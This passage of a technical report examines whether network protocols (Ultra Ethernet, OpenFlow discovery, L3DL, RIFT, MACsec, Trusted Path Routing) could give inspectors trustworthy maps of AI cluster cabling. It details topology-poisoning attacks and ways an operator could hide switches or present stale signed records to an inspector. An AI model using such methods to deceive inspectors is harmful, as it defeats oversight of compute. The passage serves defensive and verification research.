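Partial adoption would limit the benefit, since a link has two signatures only if both devices can sign. Suppose 19 of the 38 devices in the example support signing: leaves 1 and 2, spine 1, and the 16 NICs on those two leaves. Then 18 of the 40 links have signatures from both ends, 16 of them server links and 2 switch links. If the 16 NICs are on leaves 3 and 4 instead, only the 2 switch links qualify. An operator could also turn signing off on selected ports and blame old equipment. An inspector could not rule this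 out unless every port in the cluster were required to sign.

The consortium seems unlikely to impose such a requirement soon. It has deliberately kept the demands on switches low so that owners can use equipment they already have, and it leaves many choices to manufacturers so that they can compete. The other natural place for a signed field is the LLDP standard. The IEEE 802.1 working group wrote to the consortium in July 2025 to encourage joint work, and expressed interest in retry, flow control and packet trimming. But it has since stated that it doesn't intend to secure each protocol separately. A government or large buyer that wanted signed records could do more than either body by making them a condition of purchase.

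### Compliance tests and products

Meanor's announcement said compliance programs were already in progress in June 2025. By late 2026 the consortium did not appear to have published test results or a list of certified products. The specification's compliance chapter includes a format for makers' declarations, but a declaration is weaker evidence than an independent test. IETF's *AI Fabric Bench* (2026), a draft set of tests for any maker's equipment, covers the Ultra Ethernet transport but measures performance rather than compliance.

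Broadcom (2026) presents an 800 Gbit/s NIC, Thor Ultra, together with its Tomahawk switches. Rambus sells designs for the security sublayer that run at up to 1.6 Tbit/s, which other companies can build into their chips. AMD's Pollara 400 NIC is labelled "Ultra Ethernet ready", according to Lockwood's *Ultra Ethernet*. Because so much of the specification is optional, an inspector can't tell from a label like this whether a NIC encrypts its traffic, where it keeps its keys or whether it can attest to its own software.

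## OpenFlow controllers: experiments on false links

Ultra Ethernet devices, like the others described so far, accept whatever their neighbors announce over LLDP. The best evidence on how false announcements can distort a central map comes from a different kind of network, built around OpenFlow. This protocol lets one controller program the forwarding rules of many switches. The controller needs an accurate map to write those rules, and it usually builds the map by sending LLDP frames through the network.

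*Poisoning Network Visibility in Software-Defined Networks* (Hong, Xu and colleagues, 2015) first showed that an attacker could corrupt this map. Other researchers have since built defenses, broken some of them and built new ones. *Software-Defined Networks Topology Discovery Security and Drawbacks*, a survey by Ali, Muhammed and colleagues (2025), sorts the attacks on such networks into ten categories. Researchers seem to have tested OpenFlow controllers more than any other kind of controller that learns its map from LLDP frames.

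### How the controller finds a link

On an ordinary network, each switch writes its own LLDP messages and stores those of its neighbors. An OpenFlow switch does neither, and the controller does the work instead, as Alharbi, Portmann and Pakzad (2018) explain in *The (In)Security of Topology Discovery in OpenFlow-Based Software Defined Network*. In the example fabric, the controller would find the link from port 9 of leaf 1 to port 1 of spine 1 like this:

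1. Each switch connects to the controller, at an address the operator has set, and reports its ports.
2. The controller writes an LLDP frame that names leaf 1 and port 9. It sends the frame to leaf 1 with an instruction to pass it out of port 9.
3. The frame crosses the cable to spine 1.
4. Spine 1 has a rule that LLDP frames go to the controller. It returns the frame, together with its own identity and the number of the port where the frame arrived.
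5. The controller reads the start of the link from the frame and the end of the link from spine 1's report, and adds the link to its map.

A second frame tests the opposite direction. The controller repeats this for every port of every switch, typically every 5 to 15 seconds.

The example has 48 switch ports, so the controller sends 48 frames each round. Only 16 come back, two for each of the 8 switch links. The other 32 go to servers, which don't return them. The controller locates servers separately, by noting the port where traffic from a new address first arrives. The method finds links only between switches that the operator has connected to the controller. If the operator adds a fifth leaf without connecting it, that leaf returns no frames either, and the two spine ports facing it look as if they had servers or nothing behind them.

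### Four ways to produce a false link

The controller knows where a frame started and where it came back, but not what it passed through in between. Chen, La Porta and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating OpenFlow Link Discovery Packet Forwarding for Topology Poisoning*, identify this gap as the weakness behind their own attack, Marionette. A later study, *Rethinking Software-Defined Networking Link Discovery with Dynamic Randomization* (Chen, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), divides false links into four classes:

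- **Forgery:** an attacker writes a discovery message with a false origin, or a compromised switch sends the controller a false report of where a message arrived.
- **Replay:** an attacker stores a genuine message and later sends it to a different switch.
- **Relay:** a device passes a genuine message onward unchanged, so that it arrives at a switch that isn't the real neighbor.
- **Altered forwarding rules:** someone with access to the control software adds a rule that makes a switch forward discovery messages instead of returning them. A message then crosses two or more cables, and the controller records them as one.

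Other researchers use these words differently. Alharbi and colleagues call it a replay when one server passes a genuine message to a second server, which sends it into another switch. In the 2023 experiment described below, a "relayed" message is one the attacker has altered. A claim that a defense stops relay may therefore mean only that it stops forgery.

False links can do a lot of damage on a working network, because the controller sends traffic over cables that don't exist. In a test by Alharbi and colleagues with 15 switches and 8 servers, a single false link cut off between 4% and 29% of the connections between servers, depending on where it was. Failures like these would alert an honest operator, but a false link on an inspector's map causes none, because the map doesn't direct traffic.

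Marionette's false map may not raise an alarm even on a working network, because the attack adds further rules that keep traffic flowing along it. The attack succeeded against five controllers and nine discovery protocols, and in one test the false map was 92% similar to the real one.

### Authenticating the messages

The obvious remedy, which Hong and colleagues proposed in 2015, is a message authentication code, a short tag that the controller computes from the message and a secret key. When the message comes back, the controller computes the tag again and discards the message if the two differ. *sOFTDP* (Azzouni, Boutaba and colleagues, 2017) reports that computing the tags took 80.4% of the time needed to construct the messages in the first round, but only 2.92% in later rounds because the controller reused them. Alharbi and colleagues used a new random key for every message, which added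 8% to the processor time for discovery.

Spina, Tropea and De Rango (2023), in *Mitigation of LLDP Topological Poisoning Attack in SDN Environments Using Mininet Emulator*, compared authentication codes with digital signatures. They ran an open-source controller called POX and an emulated network on one virtual machine. A malicious server captured a genuine LLDP message from switch 1, replaced the switch's identifier with that of switch 3, and sent it back into the network, which made the controller add a link between the two switches. The modified controller attached a tag or signature covering the switch identifier, port and time to live, and checked it when the message returned. All the methods are meant to reject the altered message, but their costs differ:

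| Method | Network traffic | Controller's processor use |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication code (HMAC with SHA-256) | Least | Almost the same as with no protection |
| Elliptic-curve signatures (256 to 409 bits) | More, rising with key length | Higher, because checking a signature is slow |
| RSA signatures (2,048 bits) | Most | High, because generating the keys is slow |

Spina and colleagues recommend elliptic-curve signatures for security and authentication codes for efficiency. Neither would add much overhead on a small fabric. Even 256-byte RSA signatures on all 48 messages in the example would add only about 12 kilobytes per round.

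These methods stop an attacker without the key from forging a valid tag for a false origin, but they don't stop relay, because a relayed message is genuine and its tag is still valid at the wrong switch. *Limitations of OpenFlow Topology Discovery Protocol* (2017) makes the same point about duplicated messages. Alharbi and colleagues built such an attack and found that a code with a fixed key did not prevent the false link. They present their changing keys as the solution, but Azzouni and colleagues disagree and appear to be right. Changing the key invalidates old messages, but a message relayed immediately arrives while its key is still valid. ONOS's *Secure LLDP-based Topology Detection*, a code change for an open-source controller, has a similar limit. It adds a timestamp and a signature to each message, which can expose old or altered messages but not an unaltered message relayed promptly.

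In all these experiments, the controller authenticates a message that it wrote and will later read itself. Spine 1 signs nothing, and the tag does not cover its report that the message arrived on port 1, so a compromised spine can change that report without invalidating the tag. Such a signature would show an inspector only that the operator's controller wrote the message, which is not in dispute.

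### Checking ports, delays and traffic

Hong and colleagues also proposed TopoGuard, software that labels each port as belonging to a server or a switch according to the first traffic it receives, and raises an alarm if LLDP messages later come from a server port. The label has to expire when the link goes down, because an engineer may have replaced the server with a switch. *Effective Topology Tampering Attacks and Defenses in Software-Defined Networks* (Skowyra, Xu and colleagues, 2018) showed that attackers could exploit this expiry to make a server pass for a switch.

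TopoGuard+, an extended version of TopoGuard, checks for ports that go down and up while a discovery message is in transit. It also measures how long each message takes to cross a link, and raises an alarm if the delay is far outside the usual range. In the test, it found every false link. One had a measured delay of 22 milliseconds, above the threshold of 14.

The test favored the defense. The genuine links had a delay of 5 milliseconds, and the attackers' hidden channel had a delay of 10. Light travels about 1,000 kilometers through fiber in 5 milliseconds, while cables in a data hall are usually much shorter than a kilometer, so a timing check there would have to be far more precise. Genuine links in the test also had bursts of up to 12 milliseconds, which could cause false alarms. Skowyra and colleagues excluded relays with dedicated forwarding hardware, which a cluster operator already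 owns.

sOFTDP, the protocol from Azzouni and colleagues, reduces the number of discovery messages instead. Neighboring switches continually exchange short signals that show whether the link between them works, and a switch notifies the controller when the signals stop. The controller sends LLDP messages only at startup and when a port comes up. In the second case, the switches accept them for just half a second and otherwise drop all LLDP messages, which leaves an attacker little time to inject a false one. On four virtual switches, the controller learned of a new link in 5.68 milliseconds on average and of a removed link in 3.25.

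However, sOFTDP needs modified switches and does little about a relay that is already in place when the port comes up. The relay can forward the one discovery message and then the signals between the switches, and the controller won't test the link with another message unless a port goes down and comes back up.

Two other systems look at ordinary traffic. SPHINX compares the traffic that switches report with the paths the controller intended, and SPV sends test packets that resemble normal traffic across a suspect link. Chen and colleagues compare the defenses as follows, with forgery and replay here carried out by a server and relay by a switch:

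| Defense | Forgery | Replay | Relay | Altered rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication code | Yes | Only if the secret changes | No | No |
| TopoGuard and TopoGuard+ | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Delay checks | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| sOFTDP | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SPHINX and SPV | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

SPHINX and SPV do best, but they trust the control software, so they miss rules that someone has altered through it.

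### ChameleonDisc: probes that don't look like probes

Chen and colleagues examined five open-source controllers (Ryu, POX, Floodlight, OpenDaylight and ONOS) and ten discovery protocols in September 2026. All of them were vulnerable to at least one class of false link, and only three of the protocols had any added security. They attribute the vulnerability to fixed markings on LLDP frames, such as the EtherType 88-CC, which let an attacker identify discovery messages and treat them differently.

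Their alternative, ChameleonDisc, uses the fact that an OpenFlow controller both sends and receives its messages. The message doesn't need to name its origin, because the controller can keep a private table of which message it sent out of which port. ChameleonDisc sends three kinds of probe:

- **Decoys** are ordinary LLDP messages, which an attacker may try to manipulate.
- **Randomized probes** have random addresses and a random, unassigned EtherType. No forwarding rule should match them, and an OpenFlow switch normally sends unmatched frames to the controller.
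- **Camouflaged probes** look like the address requests that a newly connected server would send. The controller uses them only to check a reported change.

If the randomized probes, the camouflaged probes and the decoy all agree on a change, the controller accepts it. If only the decoy differs, the controller keeps the link the other two found and reports that someone has manipulated the decoy. If the randomized and camouflaged probes disagree, it reports a more advanced attack.

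An attacker could try to guess the random values. Suppose the attacker installs 100 rules in a switch, each matching one of the 65,260 unassigned EtherTypes. The chance of catching a given probe is p = 100/65,260, or about 0.0015. The controller requires three consistent results before it passes on a change, so the attacker has to succeed three times in a row. On average this takes 1/p³ + 1/p² + 1/p rounds, which is about 278 million rounds, or 44 years at one round every 5 seconds.

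Chen and colleagues added ChameleonDisc to OpenDaylight and tested it on an emulated network of 50 switches with 252 links between them. They ran each kind of event 100 times:

| Event | Median time until the map is right | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Link added | 1.37 s | 2.49 s |
| Link removed | 4.53 s | 8.95 s |
| Malicious relay | 4.06 s | 7.21 s |

Removals take longer because the controller has to wait for probes that never return. The team also made 100 links lose half their packets. The controller removed 97 of them from the map, after a median of 14.46 seconds, although the cables were still there. An inspector would have to distinguish a faulty cable from a missing one.

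ChameleonDisc used 46.6% of one processor core on average, compared with 33.6% for the unmodified controller, an increase of 13 percentage points. That figure may be high, because the increase was only 2.6 points in a separate test on a network of the same size. On a network of 120 switches and 816 links, the increase was 23 points, mostly from short bursts. The SAKURAONE cluster described earlier would have about 512 links between switches, so the extra load seems manageable for a cluster of that size.

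In a smaller test with five switches, ChameleonDisc handled all four classes of false link. The researchers also tried a malicious switch that relayed every unfamiliar frame. This defeated both the decoys and the randomized probes, but the camouflaged probe found the true link because the switch did not interfere with address requests. The defense therefore depends on attackers leaving normal traffic alone. Chen and colleagues assume they will, because attackers want to stay hidden and interfering would cause noticeable failures.

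### What carries over to AI fabrics

Most AI fabrics don't use OpenFlow, and their switches typically find paths through BGP. An operator couldn't simply install ChameleonDisc on them, because its randomized probes need switches that send unfamiliar frames to a controller. Even on OpenFlow networks, these probes stop working if the controller installs all its rules in advance. Administrators then have to add rules by hand and rely on the camouflaged probes.

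The results on authentication do carry over. Tags and signatures stop forgery and add little overhead, so overhead is a poor reason for leaving LLDP unsigned. Relay attacks carry over too, because an ordinary switch also infers that a device is its neighbor from the arrival of a message. The box from the ACI example, which forwards everything between leaf 3 and spine 1, would pass a signed LLDP message intact, along with all three of ChameleonDisc's probes. The defense relies on the attacker having to choose between restraint and exposure, but an attacker using this box doesn't face that choice because the box treats every frame alike and disrupts nothing.

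The larger difference is whom the defenses trust. Chen and colleagues are unusually suspicious, allowing for compromised servers, switches, applications and backup controllers, but they still trust the main controller, as do the other studies. That controller holds the keys, the random values and the private table of probes. In an AI cluster the operator runs the controller, and so could read the table or simply edit the finished map.

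An inspectorate could avoid this by running the main controller itself, but it would then be directing the cluster's traffic, which few operators would accept. A separate device that only sends probes would be less intrusive, and the operator couldn't predict its random values. But the inspectorate would still rely on a switch that the operator administers to report where each probe arrived.

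## L3DL and RIFT: authenticated topology messages in data-center routing

In the OpenFlow experiments, the controller authenticated its own messages, and the switches signed nothing. The IETF has worked on two protocols in which switches can authenticate their own messages about links. In Layer-3 Discovery and Liveness (L3DL), two neighboring switches exchange signed messages, but L3DL does not combine these into a map. Routing in Fat Trees (RIFT) collects reports of a whole fabric's links at its top switches and can protect each switch's report with a signature. ("Fat tree" is another name for a leaf-and-spine design.) Both protocols are meant to protect an operator from intruders, and neither is designed for the case where the operator itself cheats.

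### How two switches meet in L3DL

Bush, Austein and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-3 Discovery and Liveness*, describe a protocol for data centers with around 10,000 switches. Routing software needs the addresses at the far end of each link, and L3DL supplies them. For the link between port 9 of leaf 1 and port 1 of spine 1, the exchange goes like this:

1. **HELLO.** Each port sends an empty message to a group address. The message has no signature because the switches haven't exchanged keys yet.
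2. **OPEN.** Each switch replies to the hardware address that the HELLO came from. Its OPEN message contains an identifier for its own end of the link, a public key, and a nonce (a random number or timestamp that helps the receiver recognize repeated copies). The switch signs the message with the matching private key.
3. **ACK.** Each switch acknowledges the other's OPEN, and can sign the acknowledgment too.
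4. **Addresses.** Each switch sends a signed list of its port's internet addresses. If the two ports have addresses in the same block, L3DL reports the link to the routing software.
5. **KEEPALIVE.** Short unsigned messages show that the link still works. If a switch receives nothing for 30 seconds, it treats the link as down.

On a direct cable, L3DL's HELLO message should go to the same nearest-bridge address that LLDP uses. If a switch sits between two devices, the operator can choose an address that switches forward, and L3DL then treats the devices as neighbors even though no single cable joins them. L3DL links are also logical, so two virtual networks on one cable make two links. An inspector therefore couldn't find the number of cables just by counting L3DL links.

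### What the signatures cover

Leaf 1's signed OPEN message identifies port 9 of leaf 1 and gives its key. It doesn't mention spine 1 or port 1, and neither do the other messages that Bush and colleagues define. Even the ACK contains only an error code and the type of message received, not the name of that message's sender. An inspector who obtained the OPEN messages from both ends would have a signed identification of each switch, but no signed statement that the two were connected. The address lists give a hint, since two ports in a block of two addresses are probably meant to be neighbors, but the operator assigns those addresses.

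A relay would therefore work against L3DL. Replaying recorded messages might work too, because the sender chooses the nonce, and a switch that has never received a particular OPEN message can't tell that it is old. The ACK also contains nothing specific to one session. An operator who had recorded spine 1's messages could probably replay them to a leaf in another building, even after unplugging spine 1. A switch maker could partly fix this, because L3DL allows makers to add their own signed messages, which could name the neighbor and its port.

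L3DL has two ways to decide whether to accept a key. The simpler one is trust on first use, in which the receiver accepts whatever key arrives in the first OPEN message. The receiver can then verify that later signed messages come from the same peer, but not who that peer is.

In the other mode, the operator signs each switch's public key with a master key called a trust anchor. The receiver checks this signature before it accepts the OPEN message. Bush and colleagues call the signature a certificate, but it covers only the key and contains no name, serial number or maker. It shows that the operator approved the key, but not which device holds it, so this mode also relies on the operator's honesty. An operator could create a key on a laptop, approve it, and use it to sign messages from a switch that doesn't exist.

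A switch may use one key for all its links or a different key for each. With a single key, the signed address lists are harder to interpret because they don't include the port's identifier. The operator can also turn signing off.

L3DL has one advantage over MACsec and the authentication codes in the OpenFlow experiments. Only the sender needs to hold the private key that signs its messages, so an outsider with the public key can check a recorded message without being able to forge one.

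Bush and colleagues also reject the common view among operators that walls and firewalls are enough protection, partly because wiring mistakes are "very common" in data centers. They give no rate, but if they are right, an inspector should expect many innocent mismatches between a fabric and its plan.

### The 2025 review and the expiry

Bush, Housley and Austein (2024), in *Layer-3 Discovery and Liveness Signing*, had described the signatures in a separate draft, which they merged into the main one in February 2024. A year later the IETF's security reviewers examined the result. The reviewer, Smyslov, in *Secdir last call review of draft-ietf-lsvr-l3dl-14*, found that it had issues and summed up the choice of protection as "none" and "bare". The main problems were:

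- The text referred to certificate fields in the OPEN message, but the message format had no such fields.
- If a session had started with an operator-approved key, an attacker might take it over by sending a new OPEN message in trust-on-first-use mode.
- The draft didn't explain how to replace the trust anchor. Smyslov inferred that there would be a single permanent one for the whole network, which is bad for security.

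Bush published a revision on April 30, 2025, five weeks after the review. The OPEN message no longer carries the certificate, which the operator must install separately. An OPEN message that resumes a session must now either use the same kind of signature as the session did before or move from trust on first use to an approved key. The revision calls upkeep of the trust anchor "a bit beyond the scope" and points to another standard.

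The second fix may be incomplete because it applies only to messages that resume a session. An OPEN message with a serial number of zero starts a new session, and the receiver must then assume that its neighbor has restarted. On a network that accepts both modes, an attacker might still get in by sending such a message. The revision also has two conflicting lists of values for the signature field. In one, 2 means an operator-approved key. The other uses the standard numbers for signature algorithms, where 8 means a type of RSA. Two manufacturers could follow the same text and build switches that reject each other's messages.

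The L3DL draft, *Layer-3 Discovery and Liveness*, expired on November 2, 2025, according to its IETF document history. It had been a working-group document since 2019, and its intended status dropped from proposed standard to experimental in 2024. In March, Patel and Lindem (2026) told the working group in *IETF 125 LSVR L3DL and L3ND* that the plan was to ask it to adopt a different protocol, L3ND, in place of L3DL. One obstacle for L3DL is that it needs a new Ethernet group address, which L3ND doesn't.

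*Layer-3 Neighbor Discovery* (Bush, Housley and colleagues, 2026) describes L3ND, which was still an individual proposal when a new version was published in July. After a HELLO message, the two switches open an ordinary internet connection, which they can protect with TLS, the encryption that secures websites. TLS can authenticate a switch to its neighbor, but L3ND messages have no signature field, so, as with MACsec, an outsider couldn't verify a recording of them. This makes L3ND less useful to an inspector than L3DL.

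L3ND also checks each packet's hop count, which routers reduce when forwarding, to make sure that the neighbor is on the same link. This stops an attacker who is several routers away, but not a box that copies frames between two ports, because such a box leaves the hop count unchanged.

### RIFT: link reports that travel upward

*RIFT*, by Przygienda, Head and colleagues, specifies a routing protocol that the IETF published as RFC 9692, a proposed standard, in April 2025. Each switch sends a record of its neighbors to the switches one tier up, which pass it on toward the top. Each switch also sends a list of its neighbors one tier down, but not the records it has received from below.

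In the example fabric, each leaf sends its list of two spines to both of them. Each spine sends its list of four leaves down, and the leaves pass this list up to the other spine. Each spine therefore has reports from all 16 ends of the 8 switch links. Leaf 1 has 10 reports, two of its own and eight from the spines. In a fabric this small, even a leaf has a complete list of the switch links, though for six of the eight it has only the spine's report.

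With a third tier, a top switch holds much more of the topology than a leaf does. The top switch holds the full topology below it, while the leaf holds only its own links and those of the spines directly above it. The leaf doesn't need more because it normally has just a default route, an instruction to send packets upward when no other route matches.

These reports cover the 32 server links only if the servers also run RIFT, which Przygienda and colleagues allow. If all the servers ran it, the spines would hold reports from all 80 link ends, whereas plain BGP gives each switch only a partial view. But the servers' reports would be the least trustworthy part of the map. Przygienda and colleagues warn that attackers are far more likely to get control of a server than of a switch, and the operator controls the servers anyway.

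Default routes also make one deception easier than with BGP. The operator could turn off RIFT on the two spine ports that face the hidden leaf 5 and set up the routes between leaf 5 and the spines by hand. Leaf 1 could still reach the 8 hidden NICs, because it sends packets for unfamiliar addresses to a spine. Leaf 1 wouldn't need the extra route that could expose leaf 5 under BGP, so the inspector would have to look at the routes on the spines.

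### Three-way adjacency and wrong cables

Before RIFT reports a link, the switches at both ends have to confirm that each receives the other's messages. Each switch sends a discovery message out of every port, by default once a second, with its own identifier and a number for the link. For the link between leaf 1 and spine 1, the steps are:

1. Leaf 1 sends a message with its identifier and link number 9.
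2. Spine 1 receives it. Its next message contains its own identifier and link number 1, and also repeats those of leaf 1.
3. Leaf 1 finds its own details in spine 1's message, which shows that its messages are getting through. It repeats spine 1's details in its next message.
4. Spine 1 finds its own details there too, and both switches can now report the link.

RIFT calls this a three-way adjacency. Unlike in L3DL, the messages name the neighbor and its port, and the switches also include the result in the records they send upward. Leaf 1's record can list its link 9 as connected to link 1 of spine 1, and spine 1's record can list the same connection from its side. The format requires the neighbor's identifier but makes the link numbers optional, so an inspector would need to check that the switches include them.

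If a port receives messages from more than one neighbor, RIFT takes the link out of use for a time and should notify the operator. This is better than relying on an LLDP table with room for only one neighbor, but a relay that joins exactly two ports would still pass the check.

RIFT detects some cabling mistakes by giving every tier a number. Switches normally connect only to those one tier above or below, so a cable between two leaves fails the check unless both are set up for it. A switch can include its miscabled links in its record, which makes them visible at the top tier. For a stricter check, the operator can provide a plan that lists the expected device and port for each link. The operator can also install a different key for each pair of ports, so that a cable in the wrong port fails authentication.

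RIFT can assign tier numbers automatically once the top switches are configured by hand. Przygienda and colleagues admit that this makes wrong cables harder to detect, because a misplaced switch may work out its tier from those cables. The tier check also doesn't help against leaf 5, which is cabled like any other leaf. Only the plan or the keys would exclude it, and the operator provides both.

### Protection for each hop and for each record

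RIFT puts every message in a security envelope, which can contain two "fingerprints". Each is either a digital signature or an authentication code made with a shared secret.

| | Outer fingerprint | Inner fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Who computes it | The switch that sends the message over this cable | The switch that wrote the record |
| Which messages can have it | All | Topology records only |
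| What it covers | The record or other content, the nonces, and the record's remaining lifetime | The record |
| What happens at the next switch | The switch checks it and computes a new one | The switch passes it on unchanged |

Suppose a leaf in a three-tier fabric sends its record to a spine, which passes it to a top switch. The outer fingerprint on the second hop shows the top switch that the message came from the spine. If the spine altered the leaf's record, the outer fingerprint would still be valid, but the inner one would no longer match the record, because the leaf computed it over the original.

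The kind of key determines whether a third party can check who wrote a record. Every RIFT implementation must support HMAC-SHA256, which authenticates messages with a shared secret. Support for RSA signatures is optional, and switches may have no protection by default. Przygienda and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised switch could use a shared secret to forge another switch's records, and that operators who face this threat need signatures that only the originator can make.

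An inspector would therefore need the inner fingerprints to be RSA signatures, and would need to know which device holds each key. RIFT doesn't help with the latter, because it has no certificates and its specification leaves operators to install the keys.

The operator could also show an inspector genuine but outdated records. If it connects leaf 5 on Tuesday, for example, it could present the spines' signed records from Monday. RIFT protects each hop against replay with nonces that change at least every five minutes, but the inner fingerprint doesn't cover those nonces. A record stays valid for a week by default, compared with about two minutes for an LLDP record. Each record has a sequence number and can include the time it was written, but the inspector would need a newer record or a trustworthy clock to check them against.

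### Several planes at the top

A large RIFT fabric may divide its top switches into planes, each connected to only some of the spines below. These planes share leaves, unlike those in Spectrum-X. In both designs, a top switch receives records only through its own plane's cables. Przygienda and colleagues note that a plane's switches can't discover a leaf that was never connected to that plane.

Their remedy is to reserve at least two ports on every top switch and use them to join the planes in rings. The rings carry topology records but no ordinary traffic, and they give every top switch a map of all the planes. RIFT needs this map because a top switch has to notify the switches below of destinations it can't reach. *Routing in Fat Trees (RIFT) Applicability and Operational Considerations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a shared database of addresses as an alternative, but an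 inspector would learn less about the cables from it.

In the two-plane example, rings would help expose the 8 accelerators that the operator attached only to plane B. Their leaf would appear in the records at the top of plane A, as long as the leaf ran RIFT. Without rings, servers that ran RIFT would give plane A's spines evidence that plane B exists, since each server's record lists its leaves in both planes and travels up through both. But the spines would have no record of the hidden leaf, because none of the servers attached to plane A connect to it. In a cluster like Spectrum-X, the operator would have to add the ring cables between planes that are otherwise separate.

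A ring port could also be a good place for an inspector's own equipment. Przygienda and colleagues warn that a rogue device could claim the highest tier number and so obtain the whole topology below it. With the operator's consent, an inspector could similarly connect a device to a top switch and have it identify itself as another top switch. The device should then receive the lower switches' records as they wrote them, without relying on the operator's controller, and it wouldn't have to carry traffic. It would also receive updates as they happened, which would make it harder to pass off old records as new, though the operator's switches would still write the records.

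### BGP-SPF and BGP-LS

L3DL leaves building the map to other protocols, and Bush and colleagues designed it mainly for BGP-SPF. BGP-SPF sends link information over BGP's connections between switches, and each switch uses it to build a map and calculate the shortest paths. L3DL passes its links to BGP-SPF using a small part of the BGP-LS format. BGP-LS collects link information from a network and sends it to outside software through BGP, so an inspector could use it to export a link map in a standard format, whichever company made the switches. However, L3DL passes on only identifiers, addresses and changes of state, without the signatures on the original messages, so the exported map would be as easy to edit as NetQ's or CloudVision's.

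### Which design is closer to a witness

| | L3DL | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the fabric | None; passes links to BGP-SPF | Held by the top switches |
| Authenticated messages name the neighbor | No | Yes, and optionally its port |
| Signatures an outsider can check | Yes, if the operator turns signing on | Only if the operator uses RSA |
| Who approves the keys | Nobody, or the operator | The operator |
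| Status | Draft expired in November 2025 | Proposed standard since April 2025 |

RIFT comes closer to what an inspector needs, even though signatures are more central to L3DL. If RIFT used RSA for the inner fingerprints and included the optional link numbers, each switch would produce a signed list of its neighbors and their ports, and the top switches would already hold all the lists. The main thing missing is a way to tie each key to a physical device. An optional RIFT feature lets switches send other data upward with their records, so a switch could use it to publish its maker's device certificate. Somebody would first have to define the format, and the certificate would help only if it covered the same key that signed the records.

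It is unclear whether any AI cluster uses L3DL, RIFT or BGP-SPF. Wei and colleagues recommend RIFT for data centers in general and for other uses such as city networks and office-building cabling, but don't single out AI clusters. Spectrum-X and the upper tier of Meta's network use BGP. An inspectorate that wanted RIFT's signed records from a cluster running BGP would have to ask the operator to replace BGP with RIFT or to run RIFT alongside it just for inspection. In the second case the cluster's traffic wouldn't depend on RIFT, so the operator could leave a switch out of the records without disrupting any training job.

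## Trusted Path Routing: device attestation on each link

RIFT's signed records don't tie the signing key to a physical switch. Trusted Path Routing, another IETF proposal, comes closer to doing so. Neighboring switches exchange evidence of their hardware and software before the link between them may carry sensitive traffic. The proposal builds on IEEE 802.1AR for device certificates, 802.1X for port authentication and 802.1AE (MACsec) for link encryption.

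### Certificates, ports and link keys

Under IEEE's *802.1AR*, the maker gives each device an initial identity (IDevID), which the device protects from changes. The factory certificate that Cisco's APIC checks when a switch joins serves the same purpose. An administrator can add local identities (LDevIDs), which nobody can feasibly transfer to another device without their private keys. An inspector would rather rely on the IDevID, because the operator issues the LDevIDs.

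IEEE's *802.1X* divides a port into two logical ports. The uncontrolled port carries authentication and key agreement messages, and the controlled port carries everything else, normally after the devices at both ends have authenticated each other. The devices exchange credentials through the Extensible Authentication Protocol (EAP), a common authentication framework.

MACsec protects the frames that pass through the controlled port. According to IEEE's *802.1AE*, the devices elect one of themselves as key server, which distributes the symmetric key they share.

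An operator can do all this without a manufacturer's certificate. Extreme Networks' *MACsec Overview* describes loading the same secret into both ends of a link. MACsec can also use certificates, but Cisco's *Configuring MACsec Encryption* tells operators to set up a certificate authority for their own network. In both cases, the operator decides which devices can join.

### LLDP inside a protected link

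When MACsec is running between port 9 of leaf 1 and port 1 of spine 1, leaf 1 sends its usual LLDP message through the controlled port, where MACsec encrypts it and adds a tag. Spine 1 checks the tag, decrypts the message and stores an ordinary neighbor record. According to Extreme Networks' *Uncontrolled Ports and Controlled Ports*, the controlled port serves everything except the authentication software, so LLDP normally gets this protection. The frame's source and destination addresses remain readable, according to Nokia, so a device on the cable can still identify LLDP frames by their destination. It can't read their contents, and any change it makes to them invalidates the tag.

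Administrators can exempt LLDP from MACsec. Lau (2018) describes an Arista feature that sends LLDP frames unencrypted on a protected port, and McGovern (2020), in *EX4300*, quotes Juniper's command for doing the same. An inspector who learns that MACsec is on should also check whether LLDP is exempt.

The tag gives the two neighbors good evidence of which switch sent a frame. If only leaf 1 and spine 1 hold the key, and spine 1 didn't send the frame, then leaf 1 must have. An inspector can't reason this way, because either switch could have produced the tag, and so could the operator if it loaded the key by hand. *MACsec hops*, a 2013 note by Seaman, the standard's editor, repeats the standard's warning that MACsec can't protect against attacks through the trusted components. Here the operator administers all of those components.

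### Cost and use on fast links

MACsec adds 24 bytes to each encrypted frame, according to Arista's *MACsec Configuration and Operation*. For a frame with 4,096 bytes of data, the overhead is about 0.6%, or less than 5 Gbit/s on an 800 Gbit/s link. A 64-byte frame grows by more than a third, but accelerators exchange most of their data in large frames.

Hardware support may be a bigger obstacle. Seaman wrote that makers had put MACsec into a number of chips whether or not buyers wanted it, because designing separate versions would cost more. But Arista offered MACsec only on certain models in its 100 Gbit/s generation, and required a license. One of those models had 48 slower ports and 6 ports of 100 Gbit/s, and Arista lists built-in MACsec only for the 6 faster ports. If the leaves in the example had the same limitation, the operator could protect the 8 links between switches but not the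 32 links to servers.

There is little public evidence on how many 400 and 800 Gbit/s switches and NICs support MACsec, how much it adds to their price, or whether any large AI training network turns it on. Most of these networks probably leave it off. Seaman notes that links in a locked closet may need no protection, and many operators regard a data hall the same way. Seaman also notes that operators can put off protecting the links to end devices, which are the most numerous.

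### From a quote to a Stamped Passport

Birkholz, Voit and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Path Routing*, propose a service for customers who consider encryption insufficient and want their traffic to cross only recently checked devices. Each device needs a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers that hold fingerprints of the device's software. The TPM can produce a quote, which is a signed statement of what the registers contain. For the link between leaf 3 and spine 1, the procedure is:

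1. **Evidence.** Leaf 3's TPM signs a quote, and leaf 3 sends it to a central verifier, called Verifier A. The verifier can ask for quotes periodically or subscribe to changes, which is faster.
2. **Appraisal.** Verifier A checks leaf 3's hardware, identity and software. It signs its findings together with leaf 3's public key, the state of the registers, and the TPM's clock and restart counters. It then sends this appraisal to leaf 3.
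3. **Request.** Spine 1 begins authentication over 802.1X or MACsec and sends a nonce.
4. **Stamped Passport.** Leaf 3's TPM signs a fresh quote that includes the nonce. Leaf 3 combines the quote with the appraisal and sends both to spine 1 as a "Stamped Passport".
5. **Checks.** Spine 1 checks the nonce and Verifier A's signature. It also checks that the key named in the appraisal signed the new quote, and compares the TPM's state at the two times.
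6. **Decision.** If the result satisfies spine 1's policy, spine 1 adds the link to the "trusted topology". The routing protocol IS-IS then informs the other switches.

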